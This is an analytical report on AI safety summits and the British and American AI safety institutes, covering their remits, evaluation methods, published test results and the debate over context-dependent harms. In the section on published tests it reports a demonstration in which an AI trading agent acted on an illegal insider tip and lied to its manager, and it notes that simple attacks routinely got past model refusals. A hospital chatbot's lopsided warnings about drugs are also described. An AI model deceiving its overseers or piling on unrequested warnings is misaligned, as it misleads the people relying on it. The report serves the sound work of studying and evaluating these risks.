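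There was also a principled case for moving away from Bletchley's approach. The Carnegie Endowment argued in July 2024 that if governments treated AI mainly as a security problem, other countries might accept strict controls in exchange for access, and development could become concentrated in a few places. It warned that France would have to convince others that it wasn't simply protecting its own companies, which the €109 billion announcement probably made harder.

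The longer guest list made it harder to agree on a precise text. Galissaire thought that governments in such large groups often settle for the smallest common denominator and produce platitudes. Yet 27 countries and the EU had agreed on a detailed passage about weapons in Seoul, so the size of the group can't fully explain the silence on misuse in Paris. France chose the guests, and it invited more countries because it wanted to talk about access and investment. Those countries then had good reasons to support that agenda. The host's aims are therefore the best single explanation for the change of subject, while Trump's return and the race with China explain much of the tone.

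Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering calling for an end to the summits, but the series continued. India hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and renamed it again, as the AI Impact Summit. It kept the broad agenda from Paris, under the headings of people, planet and progress, and gave even more weight to economic development and access for poorer countries. Safety had a similar place to the one it had in Paris, as the subject of one of seven working groups.

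## How did the UK and US institutes define their work, and what did they test?

The UK and US institutes went on testing models while the summits moved from safety to action. Alongside weapons and cyber-attacks, the British remit covered bias and the American one covered individual rights. But most of the tests they published up to January 2025 were about weapons, cyber-attacks and the models' technical skill.

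### The British remit

The Frontier AI Taskforce became the UK institute at the end of the Bletchley summit. In the founding paper, the UK government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This is an odd aim for a public body because, unlike a food inspector, who is meant to stop people getting ill, the institute could fulfil its mission by warning ministers of a danger even if they then did nothing about it.

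The UK institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The taskforce's other jobs, such as finding new uses for AI in public services, stayed with the science department. Ministers repeated Sunak's argument that only government could assess risks to national security. They added that companies' own tests followed no common standard and that outsiders couldn't verify them.

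The founding paper set four priorities for evaluation:

| Priority | What the institute planned to examine |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, which can serve good or harmful ends | Help with cyber-crime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and acquiring weapons |
| Societal impacts | Psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions |
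| System safety and security | How well safeguards hold against people trying to break them |
| Loss of control | Whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself, resist intervention or help build more powerful AI |

This list was broader than the summit's scope. In September officials had left bias and misinformation to other bodies, but in November they gave the institute work on both. They also accepted that testing before release would not be enough to assess societal impacts, so some evaluations would take place after deployment, drawing on usage data and incident reports. The institute might also help set up a way for the public to report harms from deployed AI systems.

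Officials defined "sociotechnical" as considering the technical and social aspects of an issue and how they interact, which is close to how critics of Bletchley used the word. But in both of the officials' examples, the problem starts with the AI system, which either magnifies biases in its training data or produces convincing fakes that make people trust true information less. They gave no example of an employer or a landlord misusing a sound model.

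The institute was not a regulator, and the government said its evaluations were not a pass/fail test. That was a sensible limit for a new science, because a company could have used an official certificate to reassure customers about dangers nobody had tested for.

### What happened to societal impacts

In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced in February that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had named as a research director in October 2023, would work with the institute in some other way, partly so she could continue her own projects. Hogarth called the institute's first major project "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems".

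Four days later, the institute (UK AISI) published more detailed plans in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Tests before release would cover misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. These categories resemble the ones from November, but the institute had narrowed two of them. Misuse no longer included disinformation, only cyber-attacks and chemical and biological capabilities. Under societal impacts, the institute no longer listed privacy, discrimination or democracy. It wanted to know how interacting with AI systems affects people, and which tasks people use them for. It called this an initial agenda and expected to add other risks as it grew.

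The same document gives a fuller account of the study that Matt Clifford had described to MPs, which was the institute's best early work on bias. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and asked a language model, acting as a friend, to recommend a career. They then changed the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time.

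The researchers chose career advice because a biased answer could plausibly cost someone money. That made the study more useful than a test that only counts stereotypes. They also ran a test of that kind and found that newer image generators still produced stereotypes. But no real teenagers took part in the career advice study, so it can't show whether anyone would follow the advice. The institute said it wanted to base later tests on more realistic user behaviour.

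By May 2024 the institute was describing risk much as its critics did. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that many of the risks "won't be inherent to the model" and will come from its deployment in a given context. The institute responded with a new programme on the resilience of society, which Michelle Donelan was to announce at the Seoul summit. This led to the systemic safety grants, which paid outside researchers to study such risks. Most of the work published by the institute's own staff was still about models.

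The societal impacts team also changed direction. In autumn 2024, several months before the government put "security" in the institute's name, the institute said its general rule was to focus on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially where government had special expertise and others weren't already doing the work. The team still studied manipulation and unsafe advice, but had begun to consider whether AI could enable crime or "social destabilisation". On its research page, UK AISI said its evaluations covered cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomy and safeguards, and mentioned societal resilience separately.

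### The American remit

Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) reported that the US institute was set up to support the tasks President Biden gave the Commerce Department in his October 2023 executive order. This was a weaker foundation than a law, because a later president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress.

The US institute was part of NIST, a federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards, most of which companies follow voluntarily. The institute's strategic vision, from May 2024, reflects this background. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* sums up the vision's principles as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". The institute wanted to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support other organisations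 working on safety. It identified the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI as one of the main obstacles.

The strategic vision covered a broad range of risks. It listed individual rights alongside public safety and national security, and in it the institute promised to assess AI at every level up to its effects on society. Passages quoted by Araujo and colleagues show that the institute also planned two kinds of testing. One would look for "potential and emerging risks" in models before release, and the other would document "the range of existing risks". Britain's mission of minimising surprise had no equivalent to the second, because existing risks such as bias in hiring software were already known.

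The institute's first major guidance was much narrower, covering only misuse risk. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which NIST released as a draft on 26 July 2024, advised developers on how to describe likely attackers, set risk thresholds and protect models from theft. The institute produced no comparable guide to individual rights in this period.

### Money, staff and powers

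| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £50 million a year | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | About a dozen people in autumn 2024 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Voluntary, under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Power to demand a model or block its release | None | None |

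The British budget figure is an estimate. It is half of the original £100 million, which Emran Mian said covered two financial years. In the founding paper, the UK government promised to repeat the 2024–25 amount every year for the rest of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed the money. Araujo and colleagues' total is therefore probably too low. On this estimate, Britain spent roughly six times as much as the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The UK institute also had priority access to the government's new AI supercomputers.

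Both institutes recruited well-known researchers. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and the US institute hired Paul Christiano, who had pioneered a standard method of training chatbots with human feedback. Araujo and colleagues thought that the institutes' focus on technical work at the frontier may have helped attract them, and that the institutes avoided some political complications because they had no regulatory powers.

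Without legal powers, though, the institutes had to rely on companies' goodwill. Araujo and colleagues suggested that companies cooperated partly because governments might otherwise have introduced stricter rules. The US institute signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In *Our First Year*, a review published that November, UK institute leaders Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law, which they hoped would bring it more power and independence.

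### How a test worked

The UK institute couldn't test every model, so it chose those most likely to be dangerous. It judged this mainly by how much computing power a company had used to train the model, since models trained with more computing power are usually more capable. It also considered how many people could use the model.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that staff wrote and reviewed their methods, and a draft of the report, before they had access to the system. This saved time when a release was close and made it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. Staff used code names for each company and each exercise, and limited information to those who needed it.

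The company then gave the testers access to the model for a limited period. Ideally, they also received a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide the information a model could provide. They wanted to switch off safeguards, train the model further, and talk to the company's own testers. The institute called such access important but didn't say which companies provided it.

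Testers first tried the model on practice tasks and corrected problems such as wrongly formatted commands, which can make a model fail a task it might be able to do. They then ran the full set, using separate tasks so that the practice wouldn't inflate the score.

The quickest tests were sets of questions. In spring 2024 the UK institute used more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, some in a novice's style and others in an expert's. The models wrote free-form answers, and another AI model graded them. This grader almost never accepted an answer that human experts had judged wrong, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its agreement with the human graders was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the human graders themselves. Question sets can also track progress. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the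 accuracy of leading models rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023.

In agent tasks, the model has to do something. The testers' software repeats a simple loop:

1. It sends the model the task, a list of available tools and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model proposes a next step, such as running a program.
3. The software carries out that step on an isolated computer and adds the result to the record.

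The loop ends when the model succeeds or runs out of steps. Many of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text that it can reach only by solving a security puzzle. A computer can score these.

Testers often counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, since a hacker can also keep trying. By that standard, a model with a 20% chance of success on each independent try would solve the task about 89% of the time.

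Expert red-teaming is slower. A specialist works with the model for a long time, either following a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or pursuing an open goal, such as "make a lot of money". This method is closer to how a real criminal might behave, but testers usually have time to try each scenario only once.

To test safeguards, evaluators ask a model for harmful information directly, then try various ways around its refusals. They record how often it complies and whether its answers are still accurate, because wrong answers about weapons are less dangerous.

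Human uplift studies come closest to measuring the danger itself. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do on a harmless task that resembles a harmful one. If both do equally well, the model adds little to the risk. But these studies take too long to run for every model and danger.

The UK institute planned to combine these methods in tiers. Automated tests would come first and take one to two weeks, including the report. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of closer manual work and then, if necessary, to several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The institute called this its "ideal end state", so the plan was not yet fully in place.

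All these methods are better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't. The testers had limited time and spent far less money on each task than hiring a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might get the same model to do things the tests missed.

### The first published results

The UK institute published its first results in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five language models that the public was already using:

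| Area | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions | Most models did about as well as experts with PhDs or relevant experience |
| Cyber-attacks | 83 challenges for high-school students and 12 for university students | The best models solved more than half of the easier set but made little progress on the harder one |
| Autonomous action | Tasks that take a human expert under an hour, and others that take 4 to 20 hours | Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks; no model completed a long one |
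| Safeguards | Harmful questions, with up to five attempts | When attacked, each of the four models shown answered almost every question at least once |

The human experts in the chemistry and biology test could search the web and had up to an hour for each question, so they were a strong baseline for the models. But the questions mainly tested knowledge. The institute next wanted to find out whether a model could help someone plan and carry out scientific work, which is a harder and more important question.

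The result on safeguards was the most worrying. The models refused most harmful requests when they weren't under attack, although one complied with up to 28% of the requests in the institute's private set. Fairly simple attacks removed most of these refusals. The attacked models still answered harmless questions on similar subjects about as accurately as before, which suggests that their harmful answers were often correct too.

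The institute identified the models only by colours, such as Red and Purple, so a hospital or school choosing between chatbots could not tell which one to avoid. Each developer received detailed findings on its own model. The results did not cover societal impacts, though the institute said it was researching how AI affects users directly.

### Two joint tests before release

The two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to work together. That autumn they tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, before its release on 22 October. They told Anthropic their findings before the release and the public four weeks after it. The table gives the main scores from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

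| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level, from a set of 47 | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% is the best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

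Some of these differences are very small. In the US cybersecurity test, Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and its best competitor solved 14. With so few challenges, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the test can't show which model was better at hacking.

The US institute also tested biology, using multiple-choice questions based on practical research. Without extra tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers. When the testers gave it software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences. A model's capabilities can therefore depend on the tools a user connects to it. The UK institute tested biology too but did not publish its findings.

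Both institutes found that they could routinely get round the safeguards they tested. They added that these results alone did not show how risky the model was, because a developer may have other protections against misuse. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warned readers not to treat any of the findings as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

In December the institutes published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of the same 40 cybersecurity challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the next best model. On the British challenges, o1 tied with the best competitor at apprentice level but scored 79% on an easier set, compared with the competitor's 90%. The institutes received an early version that had trouble using tools, which may have lowered its scores. That version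 also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, and the institutes published no test of its safeguards.

Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency reviewed records of the American cyber tests. Their involvement supports the British argument that a government can draw on knowledge a private tester would lack. It also shows that the institute turned first to government security specialists.

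In October and November 2024, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore ran a smaller exercise. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on questions in 14 languages as well as on mathematics and reading. Language was a concern of the ministers in Seoul, but NIST said the aim was to learn how to run tests jointly. Some of the benchmarks were already too easy to tell leading models apart.

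### Promised and published

The table compares the areas in the British founding paper with the main results that the institutes had published by January 2025.

| Area | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Five models in May 2024 | Sonnet and o1 |
| Cyber-attacks | Five models in May 2024, Sonnet and o1 | Sonnet and o1 |
| Safeguards | Four models in May 2024 and Sonnet | Sonnet |
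| Autonomous action and AI development | Three models in May 2024, Sonnet and o1 | Sonnet and o1 |
| Persuasion and disinformation | One demonstration, of a fake social media persona | None |
| Bias, privacy and democracy | The early study of career advice and images | None |

The published tests covered even loss of control less well than the table suggests. They measured capability, mostly at ordinary software tasks, and not the propensity to evade oversight that ministers had discussed in Seoul. The nearest thing to a test of propensity was a demonstration for the Bletchley summit by Apollo Research, a partner of the UK institute. In a simulated company under financial pressure, an AI trading agent acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. The institute cautioned that a single example can't show how likely such behaviour is in real use.

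The institutes did more than they published. Ilott and Leung reported that UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year and that some results were too sensitive to release. In December 2025, UK AISI acknowledged that it had until then shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies. There may well be unpublished work on societal impacts.

But secrecy explains some gaps better than others. Publishing a detailed biology test could help someone make a weapon, while publishing a test of biased career advice would mostly embarrass a company. Timing is probably a bigger reason. Testers who have a model for a few weeks before its release can run a hacking challenge hundreds of times, but they can't yet observe how teachers or doctors use it. The founding paper addressed this problem by proposing evaluations after deployment that would draw on usage data. Ilott and Leung's review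 of the first year mentions neither usage data nor a system for the public to report harms.

### ARIA, the other American programme

On 28 May 2024, a week after the US institute's strategic vision appeared, NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to study AI in use. ARIA was not part of the institute, but Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems* reported that it would inform the institute's work.

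In NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), a fact sheet on the programme, the agency explained why it wanted something broader than model testing. A laboratory test can't show what people expect from an AI system, how they understand its answers or what they do next. ARIA would therefore test each application at three levels, which are easiest to see in its trial with a meal-planning chatbot:

1. In model testing, staff sent the chatbot fixed requests, such as a recipe suitable for someone with a nut allergy.
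2. In red-teaming, people tried to make it suggest ingredients that the user had ruled out.
3. In field testing, ordinary users planned a meal and then said, among other things, how likely they were to cook it.

That last question is a simple way to find out whether a bad answer would lead to harm, because a dangerous recipe is a bigger problem if it looks good enough to cook.

NIST thought field tests might involve several thousand people. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) contrasted this approach with traditional evaluations, which it described as centred on the model and mainly concerned with accuracy. It noted that a system can do its job well and still cause harm. Rumman Chowdhury, who had stepped back from her planned role at the UK institute, co-wrote the plan for the pilot.

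The results came out only in November 2025. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The three test scenarios were deliberately harmless stand-ins for real dangers. A chatbot that gave away the plot of a television series represented one that leaks private information, the meal planner represented harmful bias and other problems of personalisation, and a travel planner represented false information that sounds confident.

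NIST (2025) gave example scores for three applications, one in each scenario. Higher scores out of 10 mean more risk. The columns are not comparable with each other, because each is a different application and task:

| Level of testing | Travel planner | Television chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

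Model testing alone made the first two applications look less risky than they appeared with real users, and the third look much riskier. This is only weak evidence about AI in general. The model tests used three to eight fixed prompts for each scenario, so different prompts might have changed the pattern. But the results do show that model testing can either understate or overstate the risk seen with real users.

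ARIA came closer than either institute to testing AI in its deployment context, but its first round covered only conversations between a chatbot and its user. That left out people affected by software they don't use, such as a tenant rejected by a landlord's software, who may never see it. NIST said later rounds might include decision-support tools, and Schwartz and colleagues mentioned workforce effects as a possible subject if resources allowed.

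## Does testing models miss the harms that depend on how AI is used?

Testing a model on its own misses many of the harms that depend on how it is used, and the institutes warned readers not to treat a good result as proof that a model was safe. Critics and defenders disagreed about how much this matters when testing models is the main work a government funds in the name of AI safety. Critics thought it mattered a great deal, because most people encounter a model inside a product, in a setting such as an office or a clinic. Defenders replied that some dangers are much the same wherever a model is used, and that other public bodies were better placed to deal with the rest.

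### The argument from deployment context

The critics' reasoning has three steps:

1. Whether an AI product harms anyone depends on its users, its design and its setting, as well as on the model.
2. A test of the model alone holds those things fixed or leaves them out.
3. So a good result does not show that a product built on the model is safe.

The idea comes partly from safety engineering. Engineers who handled hazardous materials in controlled settings used to check each component for ways it could fail, then add up the results. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argued that this works badly where people and software interact freely, because some dangers arise only from the combination. They worked at Google DeepMind and published their paper in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. They proposed evaluating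 AI at three layers:

- capability, meaning what the system can do and what it produces
- human interaction, meaning what happens to the people who use it
- systemic impact, meaning its effects on society, the economy and the environment

For example, a capability test can count how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether people believe the errors depends on who reads them and whether the product labels AI-generated text. Trust in the news depends on much else, including how many fact-checkers a country has. If a model made fewer errors, its users might even stop checking its answers and believe more of the errors that remained.

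Weidinger and her co-authors also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of. Most tested capability, and few looked at users or wider effects. Three-quarters dealt with text, and none with video. Even on stereotyping and other harmful portrayals of groups, one of the best-covered subjects, the 83 evaluations neglected age, disability and social class. The UK institute's study of career advice varied the parents' occupations, so it tested the effect of social class, which others had missed.

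The claim that tests leave out the setting in which a model is used is the step most open to challenge, because testers can recreate some of that setting. They can connect a model to the tools a user would have, or recruit people to try it. Researchers can measure how much a simpler test misses, and the best evidence comes from medicine.

### Doctors with and without a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023. Half, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. The other half had only the usual resources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

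Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The researchers then gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, three times, and its median score was 92%.

In the trial, nearly all of GPT-4's advantage disappeared once a doctor was using the model, so a hospital manager who saw only the 92% would expect too large an improvement from giving it to staff. After adjustment, the difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed suggestions that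 contradicted their first impression.

The comparison was also a little unfair to the doctors. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 on its own, and other doctors had already interviewed the patients and summarised each case. GPT-4 might have done much worse with a frightened patient who left out an important symptom.

Other trials show that the benefit depends on the task and on how people work with the model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors from the same group of universities scored higher with GPT-4 than without it on decisions about managing a patient's care. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, tested a workflow in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians got 82% to 85% of diagnoses right this way, depending on whether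 they or the AI went first. That was better than the 75% they got using traditional resources, but still below the 90% the AI got alone. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study in radiology, found that the format of the model's advice had a large effect overall, but neither its standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved doctors' accuracy.

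Harm, as opposed to a missed benefit, is easier to see in a German experiment, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 600 participants, none of whom had medical training, received a description of real symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment and treating the problem at home. They then saw advice on the case from either ChatGPT or a symptom checker, an app designed for this kind of decision, and chose again. The table shows the percentage who chose correctly.

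| Correct choice | Symptom checker: before | After | ChatGPT: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 90.9 |
| Doctor's appointment | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Treatment at home | 13.1 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| All cases | 53.2 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |

Few participants had an emergency case, so the improvements in that row could be chance. The changes for treatment at home are much clearer. The symptom checker nearly tripled the share of people who recognised a minor problem, and ChatGPT halved it. In separate interviews, one person had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent but became confused because ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Every item on such a list may be medically reasonable, but if millions of people respond by seeing a doctor, patients who need an appointment will wait longer.

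Participants in the experiment saw a fixed page of advice and couldn't ask ChatGPT anything, so a real conversation might have gone better or worse.

### A cautious chatbot in a hospital

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. For a month, the hospital offered a chatbot to randomly selected patients before their appointments.

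The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to developers' fear of being sued, since a company is more likely to face a claim over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary scan.

Patients brought this advice to their doctors. Among those offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share of visits that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. These averages cover everyone offered the chatbot, but only 17% used it, and the researchers estimate effects about five times as large for those who did. Patients with access also said they were less satisfied with their visit and less likely to follow the doctor's advice.

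A safety test would probably have counted the warnings in the model's favour. It is hard to say whether they did any harm. Doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, and the researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. The effects occurred mainly with doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views, and hardly at all with those who stressed their own authority. No test of the chatbot alone could have predicted this, because its effects within the same hospital depended on which doctor was on duty.

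### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published a few days before the Seoul summit, criticized the UK's AI Safety Institute on the grounds that AI's harms depend on how it is used. *Safety first?* compared AI with medicines. A regulator that assesses a cancer drug knows roughly who will take it and why, so it can weigh the benefits against the side effects. Nobody can do the same for GPT-4, because people use it for so many things.

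The critique also covered changes made after testing, whether by the developer or by a business adapting the model for a product. Even small changes may have unpredictable effects or remove safeguards, so an institute could approve of one version while the public uses another. This difficulty arose later that year in the joint test of OpenAI's o1, when the two institutes received a version that lacked some of the protections planned for release. UK AISI itself described independent evaluations as a "snapshot".

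Limited access also weakened the testing. Press reports in spring 2024 suggested that three of the four leading developers had not given the UK institute their newest models before release. This complaint became less serious after the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. The critics also wanted testers to see a model's training data. Without it, testers can't easily tell whether the model might have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

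Finally, the Ada researchers objected that the UK institute could not block a release. They wrote that a testing regime means something only if the tester has legal powers of approval. That goes too far, because a bank that learns from a test that a new model is good at fraud can improve its defences even if the model comes out on schedule.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), published two months later, gives a reason for caution about such powers. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society. It ranks three official uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time, with exploring risks to inform policy first, investigating a particular company or model second, and licensing last. Developers could game the tests, for example by training a model on the questions.

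If tests can't show that a product is safe, they are a poor basis for approving it. A regulator that wanted to approve AI products would need something closer to the hospital experiment. To get there, *Under the radar?* suggests that regulators specify what they need to know and that testers design evaluations for that purpose. The report also recommends involving the people affected, who had almost no part in designing the existing tests.

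### Does misuse depend on context too?

The institutes concentrated on misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, thought the argument that harm depends on context applied most strongly there. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A developer could stop a model from helping only by making it refuse to write emails, including honest marketing. Email filters and lists of dangerous websites are a better defence, and they work no matter who wrote the message.

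Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also accepted that a company might reasonably block all nude images to prevent fakes of real people, although many such images are harmless. This suggests that asking how much a refusal would hinder honest users is more useful than asking whether safety is "a model property". Honest users lose almost nothing when a model refuses to give instructions for a nerve agent, but a product that refused to help with emails would be useless. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, similarly argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings.

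The two critics still wanted models to be tested. They thought testers should assume that people can misuse any model, and try to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. The UK institute similarly described its evaluations as early warnings. The critics also preferred outside testers, because a company has little reason to look for a danger it can't fix. Both points in their essay support having a public institute.

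### Are some capabilities dangerous in any setting?

Defenders of model testing usually argue that help with a biological weapon is dangerous in any product. Computer-based tests support this argument. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models correctly answered more than 17% of difficult biology questions, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet.

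Results from a real laboratory were different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week study in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters turned off. The rest could use only the internet.

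Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and both groups said YouTube had helped them most. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They estimated after the trial that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

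These results don't justify less concern about biological weapons, because the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025. But they do show that the argument from context applies to weapons too. A government can't tell from a high score on biology questions how much a model would help someone who has never kept cells alive in a dish. Governments still need the quick tests to decide which models are worth an eight-week trial.

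Cyber-attacks fit the defenders' argument better, because an AI agent can carry out much of an attack itself, without help from anyone with manual skills. The British evidence from 2026 points both ways. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, published by the UK's AISI with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), noted that AI agents were making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. In a forecast to 2027, the NCSC thought most hacking groups were almost certain to use or adapt commercial and open models. A group that adapts an open model can remove its safeguards and add its own tools, so it hardly matters which product the developer first released it in.

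The best reason to treat misuse differently from other harms is that attackers intend to cause harm. A determined attacker chooses how to deploy a model, so it makes sense for testers to remove the safeguards and look for the worst the model can do. A landlord or a hospital also chooses how to deploy a model, but usually without trying to cause harm. To find out what goes wrong in those cases, testers need to know how people normally use the product.

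Yet the damage from cyber-attacks also depends on the defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the number of nationally significant attacks on Britain, most of them by hostile states, had stayed roughly level since October 2025, while AI agents were getting better. The figure is weak evidence about AI because it leaves out smaller attacks and doesn't separate out those that used AI. It also predates the more powerful models that companies released in the autumn of 2026. But it shows that better test results don't translate directly into a rise in the number of serious incidents.

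### The case for a specialised institute

Araujo and colleagues gave the most careful defence of a narrow institute. AI will affect almost every part of the economy, and they thought existing sector agencies were better placed to deal with most of the consequences. But the most advanced models change too quickly for those agencies to follow, so governments needed one body that specialised in them. It could move fast because it was small, staffed by experts and free of duties such as distributing welfare, which require slower procedures to keep decisions fair.

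A government institute's access to sensitive information is an advantage when testing for weapons and cyber-attack risks, but it is much less relevant to harms in hiring or housing. A tester doesn't need secret intelligence to find out whether a landlord's software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group.

Speed is a more general advantage of automated tests. The UK institute planned to finish its tests in one or two weeks, while the Chinese hospital experiment took a month, not counting preparation and analysis. An institute that insisted on field trials for every model would often publish its findings after the next model had come out.

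Araujo and colleagues accepted that specialisation has drawbacks, and reported criticisms including that of the Ada researchers. They suggested that each institute publish its priorities in order, its reasons for them, and the areas it would turn to next. The UK institute's rule of focusing on serious harms that others neglected could, if applied honestly, lead it to work on bias or bad medical advice.

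### Did regulators fill the gap?

The defence of specialisation depends on other public bodies doing their share, and the available evidence suggests that they often didn't. In 2024, British MPs called the regulators' £10 million for AI inadequate. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reported that oversight of AI in public services still relied heavily on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure. There was also little evidence on whether the existing checks worked. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a long-standing critic of British policy, and its findings were about the public sector, so they don't settle how well every regulator performed.

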